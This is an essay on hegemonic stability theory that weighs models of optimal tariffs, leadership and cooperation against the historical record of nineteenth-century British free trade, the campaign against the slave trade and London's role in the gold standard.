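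Cooperation can still be unequal. Keohane stressed that powerful states limit the choices open to others, so states may voluntarily agree to very lopsided terms. Even if the theory is wrong about needing a single power, a group of leading states would not necessarily be more benevolent. In the example, the two largest states could use their combined weight to tax the rest of the world, just as a single hegemon could.

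### Creating rules and keeping them

Keohane's argument works better for maintaining rules than for creating them, which a dominant state may be better placed to do. *Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025) separates the two tasks in a model of trade policy. In the model, leadership of the world economy passes between countries at random, and each leader chooses whether countries trade under common rules or bargain on the basis of power. A leader can abolish rules easily, but creating them requires a substantial sacrifice.

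Carvalho and colleagues distinguish large leaders from overwhelmingly large ones. A merely large leader does better in the short run by using its bargaining power. An overwhelmingly large one frightens smaller countries away from power-based deals, so it offers rules to bring them in. In the main version of the model, only an overwhelmingly large leader will create rules. But a merely large leader may keep rules it inherits, because it expects to lose its position one day and will then want the protection of those rules.

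This happens only under fairly strict conditions. Countries must care enough about the future, leadership must change hands often enough, and creating rules must be moderately difficult. Leaders have little reason to preserve rules that are very easy to restore, so those rules repeatedly lapse and return, while nobody creates rules if doing so is very difficult. Having two large leaders at once makes the rules harder to sustain, because each is tempted to exploit its market power or leave the other to uphold the system.

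The model supports Kindleberger's view that creating an order takes a dominant power, and Keohane's view that the order can survive that power's decline. But it assumes that an overwhelmingly large state prefers rules, so it cannot be evidence that real hegemons do. It also suggests that a leader that never expects to be replaced has little reason to preserve rules for its own future protection. John Ikenberry's argument that a leading state can gain by binding itself to institutions partly addresses this problem.

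### Has cooperation outlived American hegemony?

In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) recalled a 1984 article that previewed his book. He had argued there that the United States had lost its ability to make and enforce the rules of the world economy, and he had expected it to become less willing to invest in leadership. He thought cooperation could persist anyway, and the main postwar economic institutions did survive. But if Russett was right that American control over outcomes had not declined much by the 1980s, their survival in those years is little evidence of whether cooperation can last without a hegemon.

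Another possibility is that a small group took over. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, argues that several great powers together replaced the United States as hegemon in the mid-1970s. Bailin also argues that the main international financial institutions are too large to resolve global crises and lack the necessary flexibility and resources. If so, a k-group did much of what Keohane's argument would lead us to expect institutions to do. Still, such a group needs its own procedures, and its members may cooperate more easily because they already belong to the larger organizations.

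Crises are the hardest test for any shared arrangement. Kindleberger titled his 1986 review of Keohane's book *Hierarchy versus inertial cooperation*, and "inertial" fairly describes rules that continue because they already exist. Inertia can keep tariffs low in ordinary years, but it helps less in a bank run, when somebody has to provide new money within days. Hausken and Plümper also think joint leadership is less reliable than hegemony in an emergency, although they add that governments may agree faster when they remember the 1930s.

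Their model also helps explain why a cheap rescue can come too late. When a public good costs little, more combinations of states can afford it, so each state has more chances to let others pay. The slow Austrian rescue of May 1931, which several governments could have afforded, fits this well.

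## Can a dominant state gain by restricting trade?

Snidal and Keohane asked whether other states could maintain an open order once the hegemon stopped supporting it. In his 1984 paper "Public Goods, Prisoners' Dilemmas and the International Political Economy", the political scientist John Conybeare suggested that a hegemon might not want open trade in the first place. He argued that open trade is not a public good, because a state can open its market to one country and close it to another. He also pointed out that a large state can profit from a tariff. If so, the strongest state may have the most to gain from exploiting weaker ones.

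The postwar trading system supports his point about exclusion. Krasner (1990), in *Declining American Leadership in the World Economy*, notes that the benefits of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty, went only to its members. Some codes agreed in the Tokyo Round of the 1970s benefited only the countries that signed them. Krasner thought money was different, because it is very hard to stop anyone from using a stable currency. The Soviet Union did not take part in the GATT, but it kept deposits in western banks and benefited indirectly from the dollar system.

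Within the GATT, the most-favoured-nation rule let small countries free-ride on tariff cuts that large ones negotiated. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008) cites Kenneth Oye's explanation that large countries accepted this because bargaining with every country separately would be too burdensome.

### How a tariff can pay

A large buyer can push down the price it pays by buying less. Suppose a country imports 100 tonnes of a good at 85 a tonne, and each extra tonne raises the price of every tonne by 0.25. The importer of the last tonne pays 85 for it, but the country pays about 110, because that tonne also adds 25 to what the other importers pay. An importer who values the tonne at 90 will still buy it, since others bear the extra 25. In *Should We Tax Trade?*, Costinot and Werning (2026) compare this to pollution, since importers ignore the cost they impose on one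 another and a tax can make them take it into account.

The country gains most by importing until the last tonne is worth exactly what it costs the country. Suppose that happens at 80 tonnes, when foreigners receive 80 a tonne. By raising the price, one more tonne would add 20 to the cost of the rest, so its full cost is 100. A tariff of 20 on the price of 80, or 25 percent, makes importers pay that full cost.

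This is the optimal tariff, the import tax that maximizes a large state's own income if foreigners do not retaliate. For a single imported good, the formula is:

optimal tariff = 1 / elasticity of foreign export supply

The elasticity is the percentage by which foreigners increase their exports when the price rises by 1 percent. In the example, it is 4 at the point where the country stops buying, so 1 divided by the elasticity is 25 percent. The table shows the tariff's effects, assuming demand falls steadily as the price rises.

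| | Free trade | 25 percent tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Imports, in tonnes | 100 | 80 |
| Price foreigners receive | 85 | 80 |
| Price at home | 85 | 100 |
| Tariff revenue | 0 | 1,600 |

Higher prices cost people at home 1,350, but the government collects 1,600, so the country gains 250. Foreign exporters lose 450, so the world is 200 worse off. The exporters lose 400 of that 450 because they get a lower price on the 80 tonnes they still sell. That 400 is a rent, because it costs the country nothing to let them into its market.

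A small state cannot gain by restricting trade. If it buys too little to affect the world price, the elasticity of foreign supply it faces is infinite and its optimal tariff is zero. Foreigners would charge it the same price as before, so its own people would bear the whole cost of any tariff.

The elasticity also depends on how easily exporters can sell elsewhere. If they can switch easily, they will do so when the price falls, which makes the elasticity high and the optimal tariff low. Becko, Grossman and Helpman (2025), in *Optimal Tariffs with Geopolitical Alignment*, find that when one great power raises its tariff, small countries become more dependent on the other power's market. The second power then has a purely economic reason to raise its tariff too.

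The size of real optimal tariffs is hard to determine. Costinot and Werning report typical estimates of about 60 percent from one study and 160 percent from another, both ignoring retaliation. But these studies infer a country's power over prices from economic models instead of measuring what happened when tariffs changed. Evidence from recent American tariffs is mixed. Ossa and Redding (2026) conclude in *The Economics of Tariffs* that Americans bore most of the cost, while WITA's *Foreign exporters absorbed nearly half of the 2025 US tariff shock* puts the exporters' share at 40 to 50 percent in 2025.

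The formula also assumes that a government gives no weight to foreigners' income. In *A World Trading System For Whom?*, Adão, Becko and colleagues (2026) infer from actual tariffs that countries value a transfer to foreigners only 25 percent less, on average, than one to their own residents. A government with those values would charge a quarter of the tariff in the formula, or about 6 percent in the example. Adão and colleagues attribute much of this apparent concern for foreigners to the formal and informal rules of world trade, so it may not reflect goodwill.

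### Retaliation

Other states can impose tariffs too. Suppose two equally powerful states, A and B, trade with each other, and each can gain 250 from a tariff that costs the other 450. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

| | B stays open | B imposes a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| A stays open | 0, 0 | −450, 250 |
| A imposes a tariff | 250, −450 | −200, −200 |

Each state is 250 better off with a tariff, whatever the other does. But if both impose one, each is 200 worse off than if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

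A hegemon may not face this dilemma, because when states differ enough in market power, one of them can be better off after a full round of retaliation than under free trade. Suppose B is weaker, so that its tariff gains it only 140 and costs A 270. In a trade war, A loses 20 and B loses 310. If B is weaker still, and its tariff gains it 50 and costs A 95, A gains 155 and B loses 400. Gowa acknowledges this possibility, citing 1950s work by the economist Harry Johnson.

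A hegemon in that position might do even better by threatening a tariff than by imposing one. B would give up anything less than 400 to avoid the war, and A should accept anything above 155. They could agree on a payment of 300 and keep trade completely open, so an open market does not prove that the hegemon is benevolent.

It is unclear whether the United States is strong enough to win a trade war. *Fiscal Limits to Protectionism* (2026) models a US trade war with the European Union and China in which each side sets its best tariff in response to the others. The American tariff settles at about 9 percent. The United States ends up worse off by one measure, but slightly better off than under the tariffs in force on 1 January 2025.

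### Why a large state might hold back

Gowa replied to Conybeare that a farsighted hegemon may decide against the optimal tariff. She drew on economists' work on limit pricing, in which a dominant firm charges less than it could so that competitors have less reason to enter its market. A hegemon that taxes imports heavily gives its suppliers a reason to look for other customers, or to form a bloc that can retaliate.

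Suppose the tariff in the example brings in 250 a year for five years, after which the exporters form a bloc as powerful as the hegemon and both sides get stuck in a trade war that costs each of them 200 a year. The trade war wipes out the hegemon's gain of 1,250 in a little over six years. Over twenty years the tariff is a net loss, so the hegemon's government should leave its market open unless it cares only about the next election.

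Even without retaliation, the optimal tariff may fall over time. If exporters find enough new customers to raise the elasticity from 4 to 20, it falls from 25 to 5 percent. In his 1987 book *Trade Wars*, Conybeare dismissed a similar argument about export taxes, saying that it amounts to merely claiming that the hegemon is not really a hegemon. Gowa found this unpersuasive, and she seems to be right, because a state can dominate a market today and still have good reason not to drive its suppliers away.

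Reputation can also restrain a hegemon. If it exploits one supplier, the others may avoid depending on it. But Gowa also quotes the economist L. G. Telser's warning that a fund of goodwill tempts a seller to cheat its customers and turn the goodwill into cash. The temptation should be greatest for a hegemon that expects to lose its position soon. In the model by Carvalho and colleagues, however, the same expectation gives a leader a reason to preserve the rules.

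### Trade with allies and with adversaries

Gowa thought a more serious flaw in hegemonic stability theory was that it ignored the politics of trade between states with no government above them. Trade makes both sides richer, and a richer state can afford a stronger army. A hegemon therefore has reason to welcome an ally's gains from trade and to fear an adversary's.

The tariff formula can include how much a hegemon values other states' gains. A hegemon that values an ally's gains at 60 percent of its own would charge that ally a tariff of 10 percent instead of 25 percent. If it counts each dollar an adversary gains as a 20-cent loss to itself, it would charge that adversary 30 percent.

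Trade tends to follow political ties. Becko and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Gowa and Edward Mansfield, which found that allies trade more with one another, especially when the world has two rival great powers. In *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization*, Fan, Wo and Xiang (2025) used language models to compile 833,485 political events from 1950 to 2024 and found that trade tracked political alignment across the period. Trade can also make countries friendlier, which may explain part of this pattern.

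In Becko and colleagues' model, the hegemon offers tariff-free trade to small countries that align with it and taxes imports from the rest. Using the American share of world output in 1997 and United Nations votes from the late 1990s, they estimate that its best tariff on non-aligned countries is 22.6 percent. A hegemon that did not care about allies would charge every country 9.7 percent. Concern for allies therefore raises the tariff on non-aligned countries, but it lowers the average tariff the hegemon collects to 4.1 percent, because about half the world economy trades with it tariff-free.

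These figures are rough because Becko and colleagues use military spending to estimate how much a great power values its allies, and because the result depends heavily on how many countries are undecided. With votes from 2021 to 2024, when fewer countries were close to switching sides, the hegemon's tariff falls to 14.4 percent. When they add China as a rival great power, the American tariff is 12.4 percent.

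### When the leader can choose whether to exclude

In the model by Stone and colleagues, the leading state decides whether the benefits of cooperation are a public good. It can let everyone enjoy them or accept a loss to exclude states that do not contribute.

In the public-good version, the leader begins each round by naming the states that should contribute and demanding the same effort from each. The members then decide simultaneously whether to comply. A large state produces more of the good than a small one for the same effort, and all states benefit from the total. If a member shirks, the coalition stops contributing for several rounds, then resumes.

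A small state's contribution adds little to the total, so the state will shirk if the leader demands too much. The leader therefore usually has to choose between asking a lot of a few states and asking a little of many. A larger leader wants more effort because its own effort produces more. It also has trouble threatening small states, since it would lose more by ending cooperation than by continuing without one of them. As a result, a larger leader forms a small coalition that requires a lot of each member, while a smaller leader forms a broad one that requires little.

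Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of randomly drawn groups of states, varying the leader's size from about a third to half of the other states' combined size. Where most of the others were small, the effort the leader demanded rose from 1.80 to 2.86 as it grew, and the coalition shrank from 44 to 32 percent of the others' combined size. Where there were fewer and more equal states, the coalition shrank only from about 62 to 54 percent. Participation therefore generally rises as the leader declines, though not for every distribution of power. In one of their examples, the leader could both enlarge the coalition and demand more.

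The leader can also pay to create an institution that catches shirkers sooner. This cuts the time a shirker benefits before punishment starts from two rounds to one. More states are then willing to contribute, and the leader can demand more of them. Only leaders above a certain size find this worth the cost, because free riding hurts them most. The institution broadens their coalitions, though they are still narrower than a smaller leader's would be.

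If the cost of excluding non-contributors from the good is low enough, the leader prefers exclusion to the other arrangements. States that refuse to contribute get nothing, so every state joins and the leader doesn't need an institution to catch shirkers. For any given cost of exclusion, leaders above a certain size will choose to exclude.

That makes American policy after 1945 a puzzle, because the United States was extremely powerful and yet built broad institutions. Stone and colleagues answer that exclusion would have harmed the United States too much, since it needed prosperous allies against the Soviet Union. This is plausible, but they infer the harm from the choice they want to explain. Gowa's argument about security supports their answer, because it implies that the United States would have been harmed by shutting out an ally but not an adversary. The GATT fits this fairly well,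 as it was open among its members and closed to the Soviet Union.

Foreign aid is a better example of how a dominant state's decline can lead more states to contribute. Early in the Cold War, the United States gave aid almost alone. Once its allies' economies had grown, it could credibly make its contributions depend on theirs. In 1960 it pushed to create the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, partly to share the burden of aid.

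The results depend on the strong assumptions that states know everything relevant about one another, that their sizes never change, and that even the leader would lose by contributing alone, which rules out Olson's privileged group. The most important assumption is the demand for equal effort. Stone and colleagues admit that a leader who could set a separate quota for each state would do better and could get every state to take part. They defend the assumption by pointing out that real agreements usually rely on general formulas, such as equal percentage cuts in tariffs.

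The leader in this model uses exclusion only to make other states contribute. It cannot demand a payment for itself, so the model leaves out the rent that Conybeare's hegemon would collect.

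## Did British dominance open markets, and who paid?

Nineteenth-century Britain is the main historical example of a dominant state that could have charged others for access to its market and mostly chose not to. In 1840 it made 37 percent of the world's textiles and 29 percent of the world's manufactured goods, according to figures cited in *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel* (Irwin and Chepeliev 2020). It was large enough to gain from the kind of tariff Conybeare had in mind. But over the next twenty years it abolished its protective tariffs, usually without asking other countries for anything in return.

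Supporters of hegemonic stability theory argue that Britain, as the leading state, bore the cost of an open world economy. If they are right, free trade should have cost Britain something, and other countries should have opened their markets because of British power. The argument also requires Britain to have been as open as its reputation suggests, which economic historians have disputed since 1991.

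### From the Corn Laws to free trade

In 1815, at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, Parliament tightened the Corn Laws, a set of duties that kept out foreign grain. Landowners dominated Parliament and profited from expensive grain. Richard Cobden, a textile manufacturer who led the Anti-Corn Law League, argued that the duties raised the price of bread and held back British exports. In 1846, after the potato crop had failed in Ireland, the Conservative prime minister Robert Peel pushed repeal through Parliament without making it conditional on other countries' tariffs. He split his party and lost office. *Political Economy and Peel's Repeal of the Corn Laws* (Irwin 1989) finds that economic ideas crucially influenced Peel, although he remained skeptical of political economy as a doctrine.

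The Navigation Acts had reserved much of Britain's trade for British ships since the seventeenth century. Parliament repealed most of them in 1849 and opened the coastal trade to foreign ships in 1854.

In 1860 Britain negotiated a commercial treaty with France, which Cobden and the French economist Michel Chevalier had prepared. Britain cut its duties on lighter wines by about 80 percent and abolished its remaining duties on silks. France replaced its bans on British manufactures with duties of up to 30 percent, although most were 10 to 15 percent in practice. Each country also promised the other most-favoured-nation treatment.

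Britain gave its tariff cuts to every country, with or without a treaty. France gave its cuts only to countries that negotiated for them, and Lampe (2009), in *Effects of Bilateralism and the MFN Clause on International Trade*, explains that this is why the treaties spread through France. Belgium and Prussia wanted the terms Britain had received from France, and each new treaty put the remaining outsiders at a greater disadvantage. By 1875 European countries had ratified 55 such treaties. Britain had little left to offer, so its later treaties mostly contained the most-favoured-nation clause alone. Because that clause gave Britain the benefit of whatever France and others negotiated, the supposed hegemon was something of a free rider on French bargaining.

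Germany raised its tariffs in 1879, and France increased its protection of farmers several times in the 1880s and again in 1892. By 1902 the average duty on Britain's main manufactured exports was 25 percent in Germany, 34 percent in France and 131 percent in Russia, by the British Board of Trade's estimate. Britain did not retaliate. Dormois and Lains note in *Classical Trade Protectionism 1815–1914* that the Foreign Office proposed options for a treaty with Germany three times, but Britain did not use economic sanctions. Joseph Chamberlain campaigned for tariffs after 1903, but voters rejected them heavily in the 1906 election.

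### Did free trade make Britain poorer?

Deirdre McCloskey argued in "Magnanimous Albion" (1980) that free trade probably reduced British national income. To pay for more imported grain, Britain had to export more cloth. It was such a large supplier that the extra exports lowered the price of cloth, while its extra purchases raised the prices of grain and raw cotton. This would have worsened Britain's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports. The economist Robert Torrens gave the same warning in the 1840s and wanted Britain to cut tariffs only for countries that cut theirs.

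How much Britain lost depends mainly on how foreign buyers responded to cheaper cloth. Suppose Britain sells 100 bales at £10 each and then cuts the price by 10 percent. If the elasticity of foreign demand is 1.1, it sells 111 bales and still earns about £1,000, so it has in effect given away 11 bales. If the elasticity is 5, it sells 150 bales and earns £1,350, which buys much more grain.

McCloskey's 1980 article did not simulate the effect, but a year later McCloskey and Knick Harley used a simple calculation to put the loss at 6 percent of national income at most. Irwin (1988) estimated the elasticity at 1.1 for the years around 1840 and used it in a small model of British imports and exports to estimate a loss of 1.6 to 2 percent.

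Irwin later criticized this estimate himself. He and Chepeliev call the 1988 elasticities implausibly low and point out that the model seems to produce a loss whatever values are used. Even with elasticities of 10, it shows Britain losing 1.2 percent.

Their own model starts from data on what each British industry bought, sold and employed in 1841. It has 18 sectors, and land can move imperfectly between grain and pasture. They remove a 28 percent tariff on grain, their best estimate of the protection the Corn Laws gave, and calculate the new prices, wages and output. They assume an elasticity of foreign demand for British exports of 5 in one version and 10 in another. In a second experiment they cut the average tariff by 20 percentage points, roughly what Britain did between the early 1840s and the 1860s. The table converts the estimates into money, using a national income of £452 million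 in 1841.

| Estimate | Change in policy | Loss of national income | Loss in £ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harley and McCloskey | Average tariff cut by 21 points | At most 6% | At most 27 |
| Irwin (1988) | Move to free trade | 1.6–2.0% | 7–9 |
| Irwin and Chepeliev | Repeal of the Corn Laws only | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4 |
| Irwin and Chepeliev | Average tariff cut by 20 points | 0.1–0.6% | 0.5–2.7 |

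The newest estimates are the most believable because they don't build in a large loss. Their model also predicts an 11 percent fall in British grain output, close to the 13 percent fall in wheat production between 1845 and 1849. It is less accurate on wheat imports, predicting a rise of about 67 percent. They rose by 91 to 168 percent from 1846 to 1849, depending on the source, though the Irish famine also increased demand for foreign grain.

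Even the estimated loss of 0.6 percent may be too high, because the model leaves out any effect of free trade on investment and productivity and holds foreign tariffs constant. Other countries were lowering their tariffs in these years, which would have helped British exporters. But Britain did give something up, since the same tariff cuts would have made it 0.7 percent richer if it had been too small to affect world prices.

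The repeal of the Corn Laws mattered more for how income was divided within Britain. In the model, landowners lose 3 to 4 percent of their income, while wages and the return on capital rise by about 1 percent. The richest tenth of the population, who received nearly all the income from land, are 1.4 percent worse off. The other nine-tenths gain 0.3 to 0.6 percent, partly because they spent most of their money on food. In Jeffrey Williamson's earlier model, unskilled wages rise by 12 percent and farm rents fall by 12 percent. Williamson assumed that grain land could not be used for anything else, which probably overstates landowners' losses.

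In the model, foreign grain growers also gain, because the price they receive rises by 6 to 9 percent. The cost of opening the British market therefore fell mainly on wealthy British landowners, and some of the benefit went abroad.

### Was Britain as open as its reputation?

In a 1991 article that Dormois and Lains reprint, John Nye challenged the usual picture of free-trade Britain and protectionist France. He divided each country's customs revenue by the value of its imports. By this measure, France had lower tariffs than Britain until the late 1870s.

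| Years | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| 1821–25 | 53.1% | 20.3% |
| 1841–45 | 32.2% | 17.9% |
| 1861–65 | 11.5% | 5.9% |
| 1876–80 | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| 1891–95 | 5.5% | 10.6% |

A banned import brings in no revenue, so France's bans on foreign textiles make it look more open than it was. Nye tried to correct for this by treating the bans as a 50 percent tariff and recalculating France's average tariff with the mix of goods it imported in later decades. The average for 1827–36 stayed at 19 to 21 percent. The correction is reasonable, but it relies on a guess about how much the bans raised prices.

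Irwin (1993), in *Free Trade and Protection in Nineteenth-Century Britain and France Revisited*, replied that customs revenue measures how much a government collects at the border but is a poor guide to whether it protects domestic producers. Nobody disputed that Britain was protectionist before the 1840s, but after 1860 it taxed only a short list of imports. Tobacco, tea, spirits and wine provided more than 95 percent of its customs revenue in 1880. Britain grew no tea to protect, and when it taxed an import that it also produced at home, it taxed domestic producers at nearly the same rate. British distillers paid 10 shillings a gallon, while importers of brandy paid 10 shillings and 5 pence. The extra 5 pence offset the distillers' cost of complying with the tax.

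French tariffs covered hundreds of goods, many of which competed with French products. In 1877 France charged 27 to 50 percent on pig and bar iron and 15 to 19 percent on chemicals, both of which entered Britain duty-free.

Wine is the hardest case for Irwin, because a tax on wine could protect British brewers. Irwin calculated that after 1880 the tax on French wine was 10 to 16 percent of its price, compared with 9 to 26 percent for British beer. But the stronger wines of Spain and Portugal were taxed at a higher rate, and the average for all wine was about 25 percent. Nye's *Political Economy of Anglo-French Trade, 1689-1899* (2009) later traced the wine duties to the wars with Louis XIV, which cut off French wine and created British interests that wanted to keep it out.

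Irwin is right that Britain was not protectionist after 1860, at least in manufactures and grain, but Nye's figures show how late it opened its markets and how much it continued to collect in duties. A duty can take money from foreigners even if it protects no domestic producers. Dormois and Lains point out that European taxes on sugar, coffee and tea could lower the prices that tropical exporters received. Britain was a very large buyer of tea, so part of its tea duty may have been a rent paid by growers in Asia, though nobody in this debate has measured how much.

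Britain was not the most open country in Europe. *Does Bilateralism Promote Trade?* (Accominotti and Flandreau, 2006) compares customs revenue across countries and finds lower rates in the Netherlands, Belgium and Switzerland than in Britain. None of the three was a hegemon, and all were too small to gain much from a tariff.

### Did other countries follow Britain?

A hegemon that wanted other countries to lower their tariffs could threaten to close its market to them or offer them something in return. McKeown (1983), in *Hegemonic stability theory and 19th century tariff levels in Europe*, found that Britain generally did not behave as the theory implies, and there is little sign that it pressured European governments over their tariffs. Britain gave up most of its bargaining power by extending its tariff cuts to every country. McKeown looked for other explanations for changes in tariffs,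 including the effect of booms and slumps on domestic politics.

Britain's threats would not have been very convincing anyway. Taxing German or American goods to force open a foreign market would have raised prices at home, and after 1846 a British government could hardly tax grain without losing working-class support. In Snidal's terms, other countries could see that Britain would keep its market open whatever they did.

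Accominotti and Flandreau find that many countries were already lowering their tariffs in the 1840s and 1850s, and that Britain's record was typical of the larger European traders. France had begun to liberalize on its own by 1840, six years before Britain repealed the Corn Laws. This weakens the argument that Britain's success persuaded others to open their markets. European exports grew by 5.4 percent a year in the 1850s, 4.9 percent in the 1860s and 3 percent in the 1870s, so trade was growing fastest before the treaties spread.

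Accominotti and Flandreau also used a gravity model to test whether the treaties increased trade. This kind of model predicts the trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them, so researchers can check whether pairs with a treaty trade more than predicted. In 1,342 observations on about thirty countries between 1850 and 1870, they found no reliable effect, even for the treaty between Britain and France.

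Lampe answered that the treaties were never meant to increase trade in general. Negotiators bargained over particular products, mostly manufactured goods and luxuries such as wine, and gave little attention to grain because tariffs on it were already low. Lampe divided the trade of seven countries into 21 groups of goods and found that exports rose where a treaty had cut the tariff, but the gains were too small to show up in total trade.

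Timini argues in *The relevance of trade policy* that both studies missed part of the effect because they looked only at international trade. A treaty may lead a French winemaker to sell abroad what it would otherwise have sold at home, and a model can capture this shift only if it includes home sales. When Timini adds them, treaties raise trade between their members by almost 30 percent. Members' total trade rises by almost 10 percent and their welfare by 0.3 percent.

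Timini's correction is good and makes it hard to believe that the treaties had no effect. It is consistent with the slowdown after 1860, because treaties can add to trade while other things hold it back. But even if the treaties worked well, they are weak evidence of British power. Lampe credits the treaty network more to the French practice of trading one concession for another than to British free-trade ideas.

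Britain did have some influence, though. When Napoleon III agreed to the 1860 treaty, he was supporting Italian unification against Austria, and many historians think he wanted British goodwill. If so, Britain's political weight helped open the French market, although France was hardly a weak state under pressure. Scott James and David Lake (1989) describe a less direct influence on the United States. In their account, Britain gave American farmers a reason to support free trade by opening its market to grain, and Congress lowered the American tariff in the same year that Peel repealed the Corn Laws. This is plausible, but a single case of two countries acting at almost the same time cannot show that one caused the other to act.

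### Leadership, self-interest or coincidence?

Arthur Stein's "The Hegemon's Dilemma" (1984) gives the best case for calling Britain a leader. He argues that a hegemon cannot create an open trading system by itself and has to accept lopsided bargains to get others to join. In the lopsided 1860 treaty, Britain ended its tariffs on manufactures, while France kept moderate protection and went on to discriminate against countries that had no treaty. Britain put up with higher foreign tariffs after 1879 without closing its own market.

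Patrick O'Brien and Geoffrey Pigman (1992) doubt that this amounted to hegemony. In their account, Britain adopted free trade for its own domestic reasons and did little to make the rest of Europe follow. They have the better argument about motive. Peel repealed the Corn Laws without asking for foreign concessions, which makes sense if he thought cheap food was good for Britain whatever other countries did. The lopsided bargains Stein describes also look less generous because Britain had already decided to give up most of the tariffs involved. The main exception was the wine duty, which Britain might have kept without the treaty.

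The self-interest of manufacturers and workers, who gained at the expense of landowners, best explains British policy. Britain as a whole gained nothing measurable in the first years, and its leaders sincerely believed in free trade, so the policy was not a calculated attempt to maximize national income. Much of the wider opening of European markets happened at the same time for other reasons. Krasner counted the fall in tariffs before 1879 as evidence for hegemonic stability theory, but the timing alone cannot distinguish British influence from a general trend.

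Britain may have provided a public service without meaning to. Prices fell through much of the period from 1873 to 1896, and other governments raised tariffs to protect their farmers. Britain kept buying because its voters wanted cheap bread, so producers elsewhere still had somewhere to sell. This is very close to the first job Kindleberger gave a stabilizer.

Britain also lost little bargaining power by adopting free trade with European states that could set their own tariffs regardless of what Britain wanted. Weaker countries outside Europe had less choice, and Britain was willing to open some of their markets by force.

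## What did Britain provide and take by force, finance and empire?

Some of the work of the navy that opened those markets also fits the benevolent picture of hegemony. It hunted pirates, which made the sea safer for every country's ships, whether or not that country had helped pay. In 1816 a British and Dutch fleet bombarded Algiers, whose rulers licensed raids on Mediterranean shipping, and forced them to release their Christian captives. In 1820 Britain had the Arab sheikhs of the Persian Gulf sign a treaty against piracy, after destroying many of their ships. Historians dispute Britain's motive in the Gulf. Sultan al-Qasimi, a historian who also rules Sharjah, argued in *The Myth of Arab Piracy in the Gulf* (1986) that the East India Company exaggerated the danger so that it could take over the region's trade. *British Informal Empire* (Dean 1976) notes that Britain and China fought pirates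 together in Chinese waters, and that Britain took no territory to do it.

### The campaign against the slave trade

The campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain far more. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 percent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807 anyway, and in 1833 it voted to free the slaves in the West Indies. Britain also spent sixty years trying to make other countries stop. It kept fewer than ten ships off West Africa before 1835 and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. Kaufmann and Pape (*Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, 1999) estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly from disease, and that it cost an average of 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

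Very little of that cost came from stopping other countries' slave ships. The patrols, diplomacy and courts cost 0.05 percent of national income. The largest items are the business Britain lost by leaving the slave trade (0.55 percent) and lower exports to its own West Indian colonies (0.54 percent). Dearer sugar cost British consumers another 0.24 percent. (The items add up to 1.95 percent, slightly more than the stated total, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Most of the cost therefore came from giving up the profits of slavery, which was a real sacrifice but different from paying for a service to others. As a share of national income, the policing cost about a fifth of what rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

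Kaufmann and Pape attribute the campaign to British domestic politics. Its core supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers. They believed God would punish England for its corruption, which to them included slavery, aristocratic rule and the established church. Dissenters made up only about 21 percent of the electorate after 1832, but the two main parties were just 4 to 16 percentage points apart in the elections from 1835 to 1857, so governments of both parties found it safer to give them what they wanted. In 1841 the Whig government proposed to end the tariff advantage of sugar from British colonies, which would have let in more slave-grown sugar. The government fell after 33 of its own members of Parliament deserted it.

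Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports similar evidence from Gwee and Tan, who studied parliamentary votes on whether to end the anti-slavery patrols and found that ideology best explained support for the patrols. This makes the anti-slavery campaign weak evidence for hegemonic stability theory. British power made the campaign possible, but an equally powerful state without the Dissenters would probably not have attempted it.

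Free trade worked against the campaign to end the slave trade. In 1846, the year of Corn Law repeal, Parliament ended the tariff advantage for colonial sugar. Sugar production in Brazil and Cuba rose sharply, and by the late 1840s slave exports from West Africa had climbed to more than 78,000 people a year, close to their 1780s peak.

Britain was also much more careful with strong countries than with weak ones. In 1841 it claimed a right to check whether suspected slavers were entitled to fly the American flag, then backed down when the United States objected. In 1845 it agreed to suspend a treaty under which it had searched French ships. But it searched Portuguese ships without permission from 1839 and Brazilian ones from 1845. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships there, and Brazil began to enforce its own ban on the slave trade. *Myths and lessons of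 liberal intervention* uses the campaign to argue that force should be used sparingly, but force seems to have worked in Brazil after more than twenty years of treaties had failed.

### London and the gold standard

Finance required less sacrifice, because London made money from the services it provided. Eichengreen cites an estimate that traders settled 60 percent of world trade with sterling bills, which are promises to pay pounds in London on a fixed date. A Brazilian merchant could sell coffee to a German buyer, take a London bill as payment and sell the bill at once for cash. London also lent heavily to countries that Britain did not rule. According to Gallagher and Robinson's *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953), Britain had £1.2 billion of credit abroad by 1880, no more than a sixth of it in the empire. By 1913 the total was nearly £4 billion, and the empire's share was still slightly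 under half.

The Bank of England had unusual influence over the gold standard before 1914. Keynes wrote that it "could almost have claimed to be the conductor of the international orchestra". When the Bank was losing gold, it raised Bank Rate, the interest rate at which it lent to the London market. Other British rates rose too, so foreigners moved money to London to earn more or postponed borrowing there, and gold returned. This usually worked even if other central banks also raised their rates.

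Eichengreen thinks this gives Britain too much credit. Most countries adopted gold in the 1870s because new discoveries had made silver cheap, and they feared that silver money would bring inflation. The London price of silver fell 15 percent between 1871 and 1881. Central banks shared gold as their priority, so they had their own reasons to follow similar policies. The Bank of England mainly gave them a common rate to follow.

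Britain also needed help in crises, when Kindleberger's stabilizer is supposed to lend. In 1873, 1890 and 1907, the Bank of England was more of a borrower of last resort than a lender. When the London bank Barings nearly failed in 1890 after bad investments in Argentina, the Bank of England borrowed £3 million in gold from the Bank of France. Because the Bank of France could rescue the Bank of England, the gold standard did not depend on a single stabilizer.

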